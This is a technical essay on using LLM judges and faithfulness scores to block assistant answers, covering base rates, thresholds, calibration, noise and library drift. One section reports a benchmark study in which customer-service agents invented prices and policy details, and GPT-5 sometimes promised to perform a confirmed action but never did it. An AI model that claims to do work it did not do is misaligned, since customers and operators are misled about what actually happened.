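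Exact overlap measures almost exactly what the block is meant to prevent when the aim is to stop verbatim copying. If a publisher doesn't want an assistant to reproduce its articles, software can check whether any run of, say, ten words in an answer also occurs in the articles. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) tested a filter that stopped a model from completing any long word sequence found in its training data. The model still produced near copies with small changes in wording, spacing or spelling. *CopyBench* (2024), a test built on fiction, measured copied wording separately from copied events and characters, and found that filters applied while a model writes mainly reduce copied wording. A publisher worried about close paraphrase therefore needs a different score.

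### Faithful to what?

Faithfulness has a different weakness, as the handbook example showed: it can part ways with the truth. Valjakka and colleagues define the two standards precisely. An answer fails on faithfulness if the reference doesn't support at least one of its claims. It fails on factual correctness only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the reference answer is "Canberra":

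| Answer | Faithful to the reference? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | No | No |
| Canberra, which became the capital in 1850 | No | No |
| Canberra, whose site parliament chose in 1908 | No | Yes |

The standards disagree only on the last answer, where the model has added something true. To see how much this matters, the team collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions, and a person labelled each answer for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two people's agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's κ (kappa), a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every automatic method agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other.

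The team then gave seven LLM judges different instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to the person's, and wrongly flagged good answers made up a smaller share of the error. The judges included two frontier models. The size of the bias toward flagging good answers did not depend on capability alone, so a better model doesn't help much if it is told to judge the wrong thing.

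The references in this experiment were short answers, not retrieved documents. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for systems that answer from documents.

Their definition of factual correctness counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, even when the reference is wrong. If a search retrieves an outdated page as the reference, a correct answer that contradicts the page fails by both standards.

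A judge can also mistake a mention of a false statement for a claim that it is true. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this in a system of several cooperating agents. When one agent reported another's error, the judge recorded a hallucination because the report contained a statement that conflicted with the facts. Labels from three capable judges showed the same problem when scored in the same way. A shop assistant could also be marked as hallucinating for writing "The 60-day limit you saw elsewhere is wrong."

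### Finding unsupported claims

A company that wants to block unsupported claims needs to know how reliably a detector finds them in single answers. The results depend heavily on how researchers built the test. RAGTruth, a widely used test set, contains answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, in which people marked the unsupported words. Its question-answering part has 5,767 responses from six models. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of responses with at least one marked error ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

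Other tests use errors that researchers created deliberately. *LatentAudit* (2026) presents a faithfulness monitor and tests it on equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful answers. It creates the unfaithful ones by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicts the answer. Errors like this tend to be easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a benchmark whose hallucinations come from a model instructed to hallucinate, and it reached an F1 score of 99.6%. The same approach reached only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally.

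Here F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, with recall, the share of bad answers that get flagged. If both are 67% and 350 of 1,000 answers are bad, the same proportion as in TRIVIA+, the detector catches about 235 bad answers and misses 115. It also flags about 115 of the 650 good answers, a false-positive rate of roughly 18%. The same F1 would imply a different false-positive rate with a different mix of good and bad answers, so the next section uses error rates instead.

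Chen and colleagues also found that simply prompting an LLM judge was competitive with specialized detectors, contrary to older research. All the methods left plenty of room for improvement. TRIVIA+ is particularly demanding because some of its source texts run to 94,000 characters, and a judge has to find the one sentence that supports a claim or establish that there isn't one.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a newer detector and reports AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. On RAGTruth, the detector scored 0.88 with a question written for faithfulness and 0.79 with a general one. On the hardest part of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents, it scored about 0.76, so it would misorder roughly one in four pairs of good and bad answers. Detectors for other tasks score similarly; the best system for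 unseen questions in *HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic question answering, scored 0.77.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions at a threshold. On a multi-turn version of RAGTruth, Jev's AUROC was 0.976, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.52. The set had just 12 bad examples, so a few false alarms were enough to lower the F1 this much. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One response added a death toll that was absent from its source but was labeled free of hallucination, so the benchmark would penalize a detector that correctly flagged it.

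### Whom does the judge agree with?

Many teams justify using LLM judges by how often the judges agree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an influential early experiment in which strong judges matched human preferences on chat tasks more than 80% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) re-examined figures like this in *Reliability without Validity*, using 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. In most of the tests, a judge had to choose the better of two answers.

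On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by experts, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, which they put at about one third because the labels are A, B or a tie. That can't be the whole explanation, because at that level of chance agreement, 85% observed agreement would still give a κ of about 0.78. The percentages leave out the pairs that people called a tie, and κ apparently includes them, so much of the disagreement probably comes from close calls. Answers that score near a gate's threshold are also close calls.

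The same study shows that a judge can be consistent without being correct. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. But it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. A gate scores one answer at a time, so position bias doesn't apply to it, but a judge can repeat other mistakes just as consistently. Confident AI's finding that a G-Eval score varies by only 0.02 between runs is therefore evidence only of consistency.

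A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is objectively correct. A judge can be good at predicting which answer people like without being good at telling which one is right. A shop that validated its judge only on customer satisfaction wouldn't know whether the judge catches false statements about refunds.

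A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people are doing the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that two groups had already rated. One judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't rating at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. If the shop's customers value different things from the specialists who labelled its test set, a judge could agree well with the specialists and still block answers that customers would have found useful.

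Agreement can also be a weak test because some labels are easy to guess. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) used five public datasets to test scorers that had no access to the quality being judged, and they still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A team that reports 70% agreement should therefore check what such a scorer would get on its own data. The paper also proves that neither consistency nor validity limits the other, so repeated scoring cannot replace a comparison with the right labels.

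### Completed tasks, broken procedures

Scores become a worse measure of what the block is meant to prevent when an assistant takes actions as well as answering questions. A shop's agent might refund an order after skipping the identity check, or tell the customer about a rule that doesn't exist. The refund still goes through, so the agent gets a passing score for task completion.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Three models handled retail and airline requests, four times each. The benchmark usually judges success by the outcome. The team counted a success only if the agent also met six conditions: it obeyed company policy, described that policy accurately, did what it claimed to do, reported data correctly, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question.

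| Model | Retail, outcome only | Retail, all conditions | Airline, outcome only | Airline, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's retail successes fell by about a quarter and Mistral's by about three quarters. Mistral had been ahead of Kimi on retail tasks but dropped behind it. Mistral often invented prices and flight details or got refund sums wrong. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry it out and never did. A customer would find that failure hard to notice because the message reads like good service.

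GPT-5 also acted as the judge for these conditions, including for its own conversations. People checked a random sample of 150 errors it reported and confirmed 89% of them. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes it had rejected and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the rejections. Some of the mistaken rejections were due to differences in wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable". These checks covered violations that the judge reported, so they don't show how many it missed. The judge also received information about the correct solution to each task, which a live gate wouldn't have.

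These models are no longer the newest, and better ones may break fewer rules. But a gate on task completion still can't detect a violation that leaves the outcome unchanged. A company that wants to prevent such violations has to score how the model does the task.

### The case for well-specified judges

Defenders of LLM judges can fairly blame many of these failures on vague questions or weak models. When the question is narrow and the judge is strong, agreement with people can be high. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tests judges on whether two database records describe the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the consensus of two human annotators at a κ of 0.87, and even GPT-4o mini reached 0.74. However, the sample had only about a hundred pairs, and the task is much better defined than judging a chatbot's answer.

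Norman and colleagues provide broader support, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer about 96% of the time (κ = 0.875) on JudgeBench's 350 items, which include mathematics and coding. Choosing between two answers is easier than a gate's task, though, because one of the two is known to be better and the judge can compare them directly.

How well an LLM judge agrees with people also depends on the form of the question. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, compared three recent LLM judges with human annotators. The judges matched 96% to 98% of the human labels for whether something occurred in a text. On quality scores from 1 to 5, the best judge's ranking of the cases had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking. A gate that checks whether an answer mentions a refund deadline is therefore more likely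 to match human judgment than one that scores how good the answer is.

The closest test of an actual gate comes from Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain. Zhu chose which facts went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true totals, which would look excellent in an evaluation report. But when Zhu set a pass mark of between four and seven facts, 4% to 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, depending on the mark.

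Nearly all the judge's errors were acceptances of facts that were absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a gate built on it would rarely block a good answer but would let some bad ones through. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of them. This is an advantage of a detailed checklist over a single score for overall quality, which wouldn't show a team which criteria to fix first. The judge also failed to return ten clean verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers, and a production gate would have to either pass or block such answers by default.

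These results support using a judge for a specific question after testing it against labels for that question, rather than assuming that any capable model will do. Price isn't a reliable guide either. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B reached a κ of 0.28, while GPT-oss 120B reached 0.69 at a sixth of the price per input token.

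## How many good answers does a threshold block, and how many bad ones pass?

Once a team has tested its judge against labels, it can estimate how a gate will affect live traffic. It needs three numbers: the share of answers that are bad, the share of bad answers the gate stops (its catch rate), and the share of good answers it stops (its false-block rate).

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, and 4% of them are bad. The gate blocks 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones.

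| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good answers | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The gate blocks 480 good answers and lets 80 bad ones through. Of the 800 answers it replaces with the stock message, only 320, or 40%, are bad. Most of the blocked answers are good, even though the false-block rate is only 5%, because there are 24 times as many good answers as bad ones. The gate does reduce the share of bad answers among those that customers read, from 4% to 0.9%.

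The share of correct blocks depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are bad before the gate acts. If the shop improves its assistant until only 1% of answers are bad, the same gate makes 80 correct blocks and 495 false ones, so 14% are correct. If 20% of answers are bad, 80% of the blocks are correct. Improving the product therefore makes each block less likely to be correct.

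### Error rates of real detectors

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured this effect for tools that look for made-up or faulty references in scientific papers, taking 2% as a realistic share of bad references. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones, so at that base rate about 16% of its flags would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16% of the valid references, so about 10% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70% of the valid references, and fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must review every flag, which a blocking gate omits.

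Detectors of unsupported claims have similar trouble. On RAGTruth, *HalluGuard* (2025), a small model trained for this job, caught 77.7% of hallucinations and passed 90.7% of the grounded content. Chen and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy for an LLM judge, and the false-block rate follows from those three numbers. Applied to 10,000 answers of which 4% are bad, the measured rates give:

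| Detector and test set | Catch rate | False-block rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluGuard*, RAGTruth | 77.7% | 9.3% | 311 | 893 | 26% |
| LLM judge, RAGTruth | 85.6% | 20.5% | 342 | 1,969 | 15% |
| LLM judge, TRIVIA+ | 82.1% | 28.9% | 328 | 2,776 | 11% |

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and a current one may do better. The shop's answers could also be easier or harder to judge than those in the test sets. But a team that expected its own gate to match the judge's 48% precision on RAGTruth would be far too optimistic, because bad answers were much more common in that test.

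The wording of the prompt can also change these rates. When Kim and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing the task, the same model's false-positive rate moved by 10 to 37 percentage points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. A published ranking can help a team choose a judge, but the team has to measure the false-block rate with its own prompt.

### Several gates on one answer

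DataRobot's sample configuration puts three blocking guards on each response, for faithfulness, task adherence and guideline adherence. If each guard stops 5% of good answers and their errors are independent, a good answer passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so together they stop about 14%. For the shop, that is 1,369 good answers blocked a month, compared with 480 for a single guard.

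The total could range from 5%, if all three guards made exactly the same mistakes, to 15%, if their mistakes never overlapped. Guards that share a judge model probably make some of the same mistakes, which would keep the total below 14%.

If three guards checked for the same failure, each caught 80% of cases, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 99.2%. But DataRobot's three guards check for different failures, so adding a guideline check does little to catch an invented refund policy.

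When several scorers are designed to detect the same failure, the software can block an answer only if at least two of them flag it. With three independent scorers, this rule blocks 0.7% of good answers and catches 90% of bad ones, both better than a single scorer's rates. Real scorers are rarely independent, so the gain will be smaller.

Kim and colleagues let models look up each reference in several databases, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose to roughly 3.4 times its level without lookups, because any one database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it, and sending the other cases to a person.

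### Thresholds in product documentation

Cloud providers sell similar checks as a service. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check in Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. The check scores each answer separately for grounding in the source and relevance to the question, and it can block the answer if either score is too low. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an Azure service whose fast mode, meant for live applications, returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded". Microsoft also has a groundedness evaluator, which it says rates answers from 1 to 5 and passes those rated 3 or higher by default.

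| Product | Score | Documented threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval faithfulness | Share of claims that don't contradict the source | Default 0.5, sample code 0.7 |
| Cloud APIM faithfulness | Share of claims judged faithful | Default 0.8 |
| DataRobot faithfulness | One verdict, 0 or 1 | Sample blocks at exactly 0 |
| LiteLLM judge | Weighted rating from 0 to 100 | Default 80 |
| AWS Bedrock | Grounding and relevance, scored separately | Customer sets each from 0 to 0.99; 0.7 suggested for some uses |
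| Microsoft Azure, fast mode | Grounded or ungrounded | None to set |
| Microsoft evaluator | Rating from 1 to 5 | Default 3 |

None of these pages supports its threshold with a test set, a catch rate or a false-block rate. AWS says a higher threshold makes Bedrock more likely to block ungrounded content, but doesn't estimate how many good answers it would also block.

AWS calls a threshold of 0.7 "a reasonable starting point", but only for conversational and reasoning uses on Bedrock's Standard tier. Customers who don't choose a tier get Classic, where reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing lower the grounding score. A team that copies 0.7 without choosing a tier is therefore using it with a different scorer from the one AWS's advice covers. AWS tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before they change tiers.

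Copying a threshold between products is even riskier. DataRobot's rule of blocking at exactly 0 makes sense for a yes-or-no verdict. With a ratio like Cloud APIM's, the same rule would let through an answer with nine invented claims and one supported claim, because that answer scores 0.1.

The word "threshold" can mislead. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* suggests that chatbots can filter out likely hallucinations by setting a citation threshold. According to the technical reference, *google.cloud.discoveryengine v1beta.types.CheckGroundingSpec*, this setting defaults to 0.6 and controls whether the service must cite a given fact for a given claim. The service reports a separate support score for the whole answer, and a team that wants to block answers on that score must still choose a cut-off.

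### The effect of answer length

When the score is the share of an answer's claims that the handbook supports, a fixed threshold can let a long answer pass with a false claim that would block a shorter one. Suppose the shop blocks answers that score below 0.8, and the assistant falsely promises free return shipping. If the answer has four claims and only that one is false, it scores 0.75 and the gate blocks it. If the assistant adds a fifth, supported claim that the customer didn't ask about, such as the shop's opening hours, the answer scores 0.80 and passes with the false promise still in it.

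At this threshold, an answer with up to four claims passes only if all of them are supported. An answer with five to nine claims can pass with one unsupported claim, and an answer with ten to fourteen can pass with two.

The judge's mistakes have the opposite effect on short answers. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another. One mistake is enough to block a perfect answer with four claims, so the threshold blocks 7.8% of these answers. A perfect answer with five claims is blocked only if the judge makes at least two mistakes, which happens 0.4% of the time, about a twentieth as often.

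DeepEval has a strict mode that gives any answer with a failed claim a score of 0. Extra true claims can then no longer offset a false one, but each extra claim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. With the same 2% error rate, strict mode would block 18% of perfect answers with ten claims and 33% of those with twenty.

Azure's service offers a similar choice. Microsoft's *Quickstart* shows that it returns both a yes-or-no flag and the proportion of the text that is ungrounded. A gate on the flag works like strict mode, while a gate on the proportion lets longer answers contain more ungrounded text.

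### Choosing a threshold from costs

A false block and a missed failure rarely do equal harm. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* says missed failures may be worse in medical advice, while false blocks may be worse in creative applications. It also says teams would almost never use a slow or non-deterministic LLM judge as a live guardrail, since most guardrails need very low false-positive rates, though some uses may differ.

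A team can turn its view of these harms into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a particular answer is bad, C_block the cost of blocking a good answer, and C_miss the cost of delivering a bad one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, and delivering has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

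Suppose a false block costs the shop €2, because some customers then phone the support line, and a missed failure costs €8 in refunds and complaints. The shop should block an answer when the probability that it is bad exceeds 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If a missed failure cost €38, the cut-off would be 2/(2 + 38), or 5%.

With the first pair of costs, the gate saves money even though 60% of its blocks are wrong. Without it, the 400 bad answers cost €3,200 a month. With it, 480 false blocks cost €960 and 80 missed failures cost €640, for a total of €1,600. But if a missed failure cost €2, the same as a false block, the gate would raise the monthly cost from €800 to €1,120. This gate breaks even when a missed failure costs 1.5 times as much as a false block.

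The formula assumes that blocking a bad answer costs the shop nothing, although the customer still leaves without an answer. If there is a cost, the shop should subtract it from C_miss, which raises the cut-off.

Human review is a third option. If a review costs €1 and the reviewer is always right, the shop should deliver answers whose probability of being bad is below 12.5%, block those above 50% and send the rest to a person. For the assistant in this example, the reviewer would have to respond within a few seconds, which many companies can't arrange.

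Researchers often choose thresholds without considering the consequences of each kind of error. *InterpDetect* (2025) compares hallucination detectors, including Ragas's faithfulness score and TruLens's version of it, and sets each detector's threshold to maximize F1 on the data. F1 weights false blocks and missed failures equally, so on the same data this method would give a pharmacy and a film-recommendation service the same threshold.

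### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, and a raw score isn't one. If the judge is right, a faithfulness score of 0.75 means that a quarter of the answer's claims lack support, so the answer certainly contains an unsupported claim. It doesn't mean that the answer has a 25% chance of being bad.

The shop can find the probability by labelling live answers. It should collect them in shadow mode, which means that the gate records its decisions but doesn't act on them. Suppose people label 1,000 answers and get this result:

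| Faithfulness score | Answers | Bad answers | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.8 or higher | 850 | 12 | 1.4% |

With a cut-off of 20%, the shop should block only the first group. For these 1,000 answers, having no gate costs €320 and a threshold of 0.5 costs €220. A threshold of 0.8, Cloud APIM's default, costs €340, so the shop would do better without a gate. Compared with 0.5, it would block 100 more answers, 8 of them bad and 92 good.

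A smooth curve can replace the groups. Platt scaling, a common method, converts scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested it on several ways of scoring confidence in an answer. The best scoring method began with an expected calibration error of 0.22, meaning that its scores were on average about 22 percentage points away from the share of answers that were correct. Platt scaling cut this to 0.006. Before the correction, this scoring method was under-confident, so a gate that treated its scores as probabilities would have been too strict. A model that scored its own answers was over-confident, so the same gate would have been too lenient with its answers.

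Calibration doesn't help a scorer tell good answers from bad ones. After rescaling, every method in that study had a calibration error of 0.020 or less, but the Brier score was 0.09 for the best method and 0.13 for the LLM judge. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a judge gives good and bad answers the same scores, perfect calibration will assign every answer the base rate.

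More flexible curves can overfit when there is little data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression, which fits a staircase instead of a smooth curve, memorized its training data when the scores took only a few distinct values. Platt scaling was the most robust default. Faithfulness scores for short answers also take only a few values, so isotonic regression would probably overfit them too.

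Small samples limit what a team can learn about rare failures. If 4% of answers are bad, a random sample of 500 will contain about 20 bad ones. If the gate catches 16 of 20, its catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. To narrow that range, a team can label more low-scoring answers, where bad ones are concentrated, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the rates.

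The probabilities also change with the base rate. Suppose the shop improves its assistant and the share of bad answers falls from 4% to 1%, while good and bad answers each keep the same distribution of scores. An answer that used to have a 40% chance of being bad now has about a 14% chance. The shop should stop blocking it, even though its score is the same.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods choose a threshold that limits the share of bad answers among those delivered. Researchers call this selective prediction, because the system answers only when its score is high enough. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with the strictest threshold. It takes the error rate among the n labelled answers that pass, adds a safety margin, and checks whether the sum is within the target. If it is, the procedure tries the next lower threshold,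 and it stops at the first failure. In the simplest version, the margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose the shop wants at most 5% of delivered answers to be bad and accepts a 5% chance of failure. In its labelled sample, 850 answers scored 0.8 or higher, and 1.4% of them were bad. Adding the margin of 4.7 percentage points gives an upper limit of 6.1%, so the procedure can't certify this threshold, even though only 4% of the shop's answers were bad with no gate. The simple margin is very cautious when errors are rare. An exact calculation for yes-or-no errors gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for the same 850 answers, well within the target.

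The guarantee assumes that live answers resemble the labelled ones, so it may no longer hold after a product launch or a change in the questions customers ask. It also limits only the bad answers that customers receive, so a gate could meet it while blocking most of the good ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lighter method for controlling the same error rate, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately in a finite sample.

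A related method, from *Trust or Escalate* (2024), starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger, more expensive one only when the first judge's estimated confidence is low. On a set of chat comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% while giving a verdict on almost 80% of cases. The judges in this test compared two answers, whereas a gate has to decide whether to block a single answer. A gate built this way would also need a rule for the roughly one in five cases that got no verdict.

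### When the same answer gets different scores

A judge can score the same answer differently each time. Suppose an answer's scores average 0.82 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would block this answer about a third of the time. With the same standard deviation, it would block an answer that averages 0.95 only about once in 700 runs.

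Offline averages hide this noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 examples per task ten times on faithfulness and other metrics. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

Single verdicts vary much more. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while the verdicts on others split almost evenly. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality for each pair, so this was a hard test. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

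Teams often set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely next word and should in theory give the same output every time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at this setting, with the model version fixed, and ran each one ten times on the same comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between two runs only 0.13% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 4.9% of the time. The rate for the least stable judge was between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where Gemini's verdict varied at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

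These tests mostly compared pairs of answers, so their rates don't transfer directly to a gate that scores one answer at a time. But they show that a team should measure its own judge's stability, especially near the threshold.

Repeated scoring reduces the noise but costs more. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Running the calls at the same time can limit the delay, but the operator still pays for all of them. Repetition also doesn't remove a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge was precise but wrong in its own direction, so repeating the scoring makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

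### When there is no usable score

Sometimes the software can't extract a verdict from the judge's reply. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for websites, sent 600 cases to a strong LLM judge, and 45 of the replies (7.5%) had no verdict that could be extracted. The researchers left those cases out of the analysis, but a gate has to either pass or block every output.

Ayyagari found a worse rate in a pilot test, where about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict. Many hit the length limit before reaching the verdict at the end. Ayyagari had given the model an unusually small reasoning budget and doesn't consider the figure typical. When the software forced the judge to fill in a fixed form with a field for the verdict, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid.

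A misread score is harder to notice than a missing one because the log shows an ordinary score. DataRobot's sample safety judge takes the first digit from 1 to 5 in the reply as the score, which can block a good answer or let a bad one through. If the judge writes "This falls far short of a 5, so I rate it 1", the software reads a 5 and delivers the answer.

Other scores are undefined, such as the faithfulness ratio of an answer that contains no claims. Many programming languages represent such a score as "not a number", and any comparison between that value and a threshold is false. The rule "block if the score is below 0.8" would therefore deliver the answer, and the rule "deliver if the score is at least 0.8" would block it, even though the two rules treat every defined score the same.

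Scores can also arrive too late to block a bad answer, or not at all. AWS warns that when Bedrock streams an answer, showing it as the model writes, a user may receive an irrelevant response in full before the check flags it. LiteLLM ends the stream when its judge rejects an answer. By default, DataRobot's guards let an answer through if they take longer than ten seconds. LiteLLM also lets an answer through if the call to its judge fails or the software can't parse the verdict.

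The cost rule also helps decide whether to fail open or closed. When an answer has no score, the best estimate of p is the share of unscored answers that are bad. Suppose the judge fails to score 200 of the shop's 10,000 answers, and 4% of those 200 are bad, the same share as in the rest of the traffic. Failing open delivers 8 bad answers and costs €64, while failing closed blocks 192 good answers and costs €384. At this base rate, failing closed is cheaper only if delivering a bad answer costs more than 24 times as much as blocking a good one.

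Unscored answers may be worse than average. Long source texts take longer to check, so answers based on them are more likely to time out. If those answers are also wrong more often, timeouts will affect some of the answers that most need checking. Chen and colleagues also found that every detector they tested did worse when the source had more than 5,000 characters. If 25% of the 200 unscored answers were bad, failing open would cost €400 and failing closed would cost €300.

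During a judge outage, a gate that fails closed takes the whole assistant offline, while one that fails open lets every answer through unchecked. If the judge and the assistant use the same model deployment in LiteLLM, repeated judge failures can also make the gateway temporarily stop sending traffic to that deployment, including customers' questions. LiteLLM logs these failures under their own status, so a team can count unscored answers separately from those that passed.

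## What happens when the scoring library is upgraded?

The shop picked its threshold of 0.5 by labelling 1,000 answers, all scored with the same version of one software package. When a developer installs a newer version, the metric's name and the gate's threshold don't change, but the same answer may get a different score. This problem, called library drift, can occur when a release changes how the software splits text into words, how it phrases the judge's prompt, which judge it uses by default, or even whether a high score is good or bad.

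Upgrading the scoring library can change the scores it produces. In offline evaluation, this mainly makes new results hard to compare with old ones, and a team can fix that by rescoring both systems with the new version. A production gate, however, acts on the new scores from the first request after the upgrade. The team measured the gate's catch rate and false-block rate with the old version, so it doesn't yet know what they are with the new one.

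### Word counts that depend on the software

An upgrade can change ROUGE scores too. ROUGE only counts shared words, but the count depends on which words the software treats as the same. Many packages can apply stemming, which reduces words to a stem so that "returning" matches "return". Suppose the shop's assistant answers, "The shop refunds any customer returning a shoe within 30 days." The policy sentence is still "Customers may return shoes within 30 days for a full refund." Without stemming, the texts share only "a", "within", "30" and "days", so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 8/22, or 0.36. With stemming, "refunds", "customer", "returning" and "shoe" match too, and F1 doubles to 16/22, or 0.73. If a new release turned stemming on by default, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would start letting this answer through.

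Average effects are much smaller. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured them with a simple summarizer that copies the first three sentences of a news article. On a scale from 0 to 100, stemming raised the average ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points, and ignoring common words such as "the" lowered it by 2.21. These changes are small for a gate, but they are large for research because the five best models on the same articles differed by only 0.50 points on average. Some settings had larger effects, such as not splitting the text into sentences first, which lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17 points.

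Grusky also compared 17 ROUGE packages with the original program, text by text, and only one matched it throughout. About a third of the 2,834 papers in the review cited a package, and 76% of those citations were to software with scoring errors. The error table counts mismatches but doesn't give their size, so some may be trivial. A package can also be right with one setting and wrong with another. The widely used rouge-score package scored every text correctly on ROUGE-1 without stemming, but scored 14% of them incorrectly with it. Another package scored each text correctly and added random noise only to the averages, which would distort the results in a research paper but wouldn't affect a gate.

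Fixing a bug in the scoring library can break a gate that worked with the bug in place. Earlier versions of several packages swapped the answer and the reference, which leaves F1 unchanged but exchanges precision and recall. For the 12-word quotation from 300 retrieved words, a package with this bug would report a precision of 0.04 instead of 1. If a team had set a very low threshold to suit those scores, its gate would let nearly everything through after the fix.

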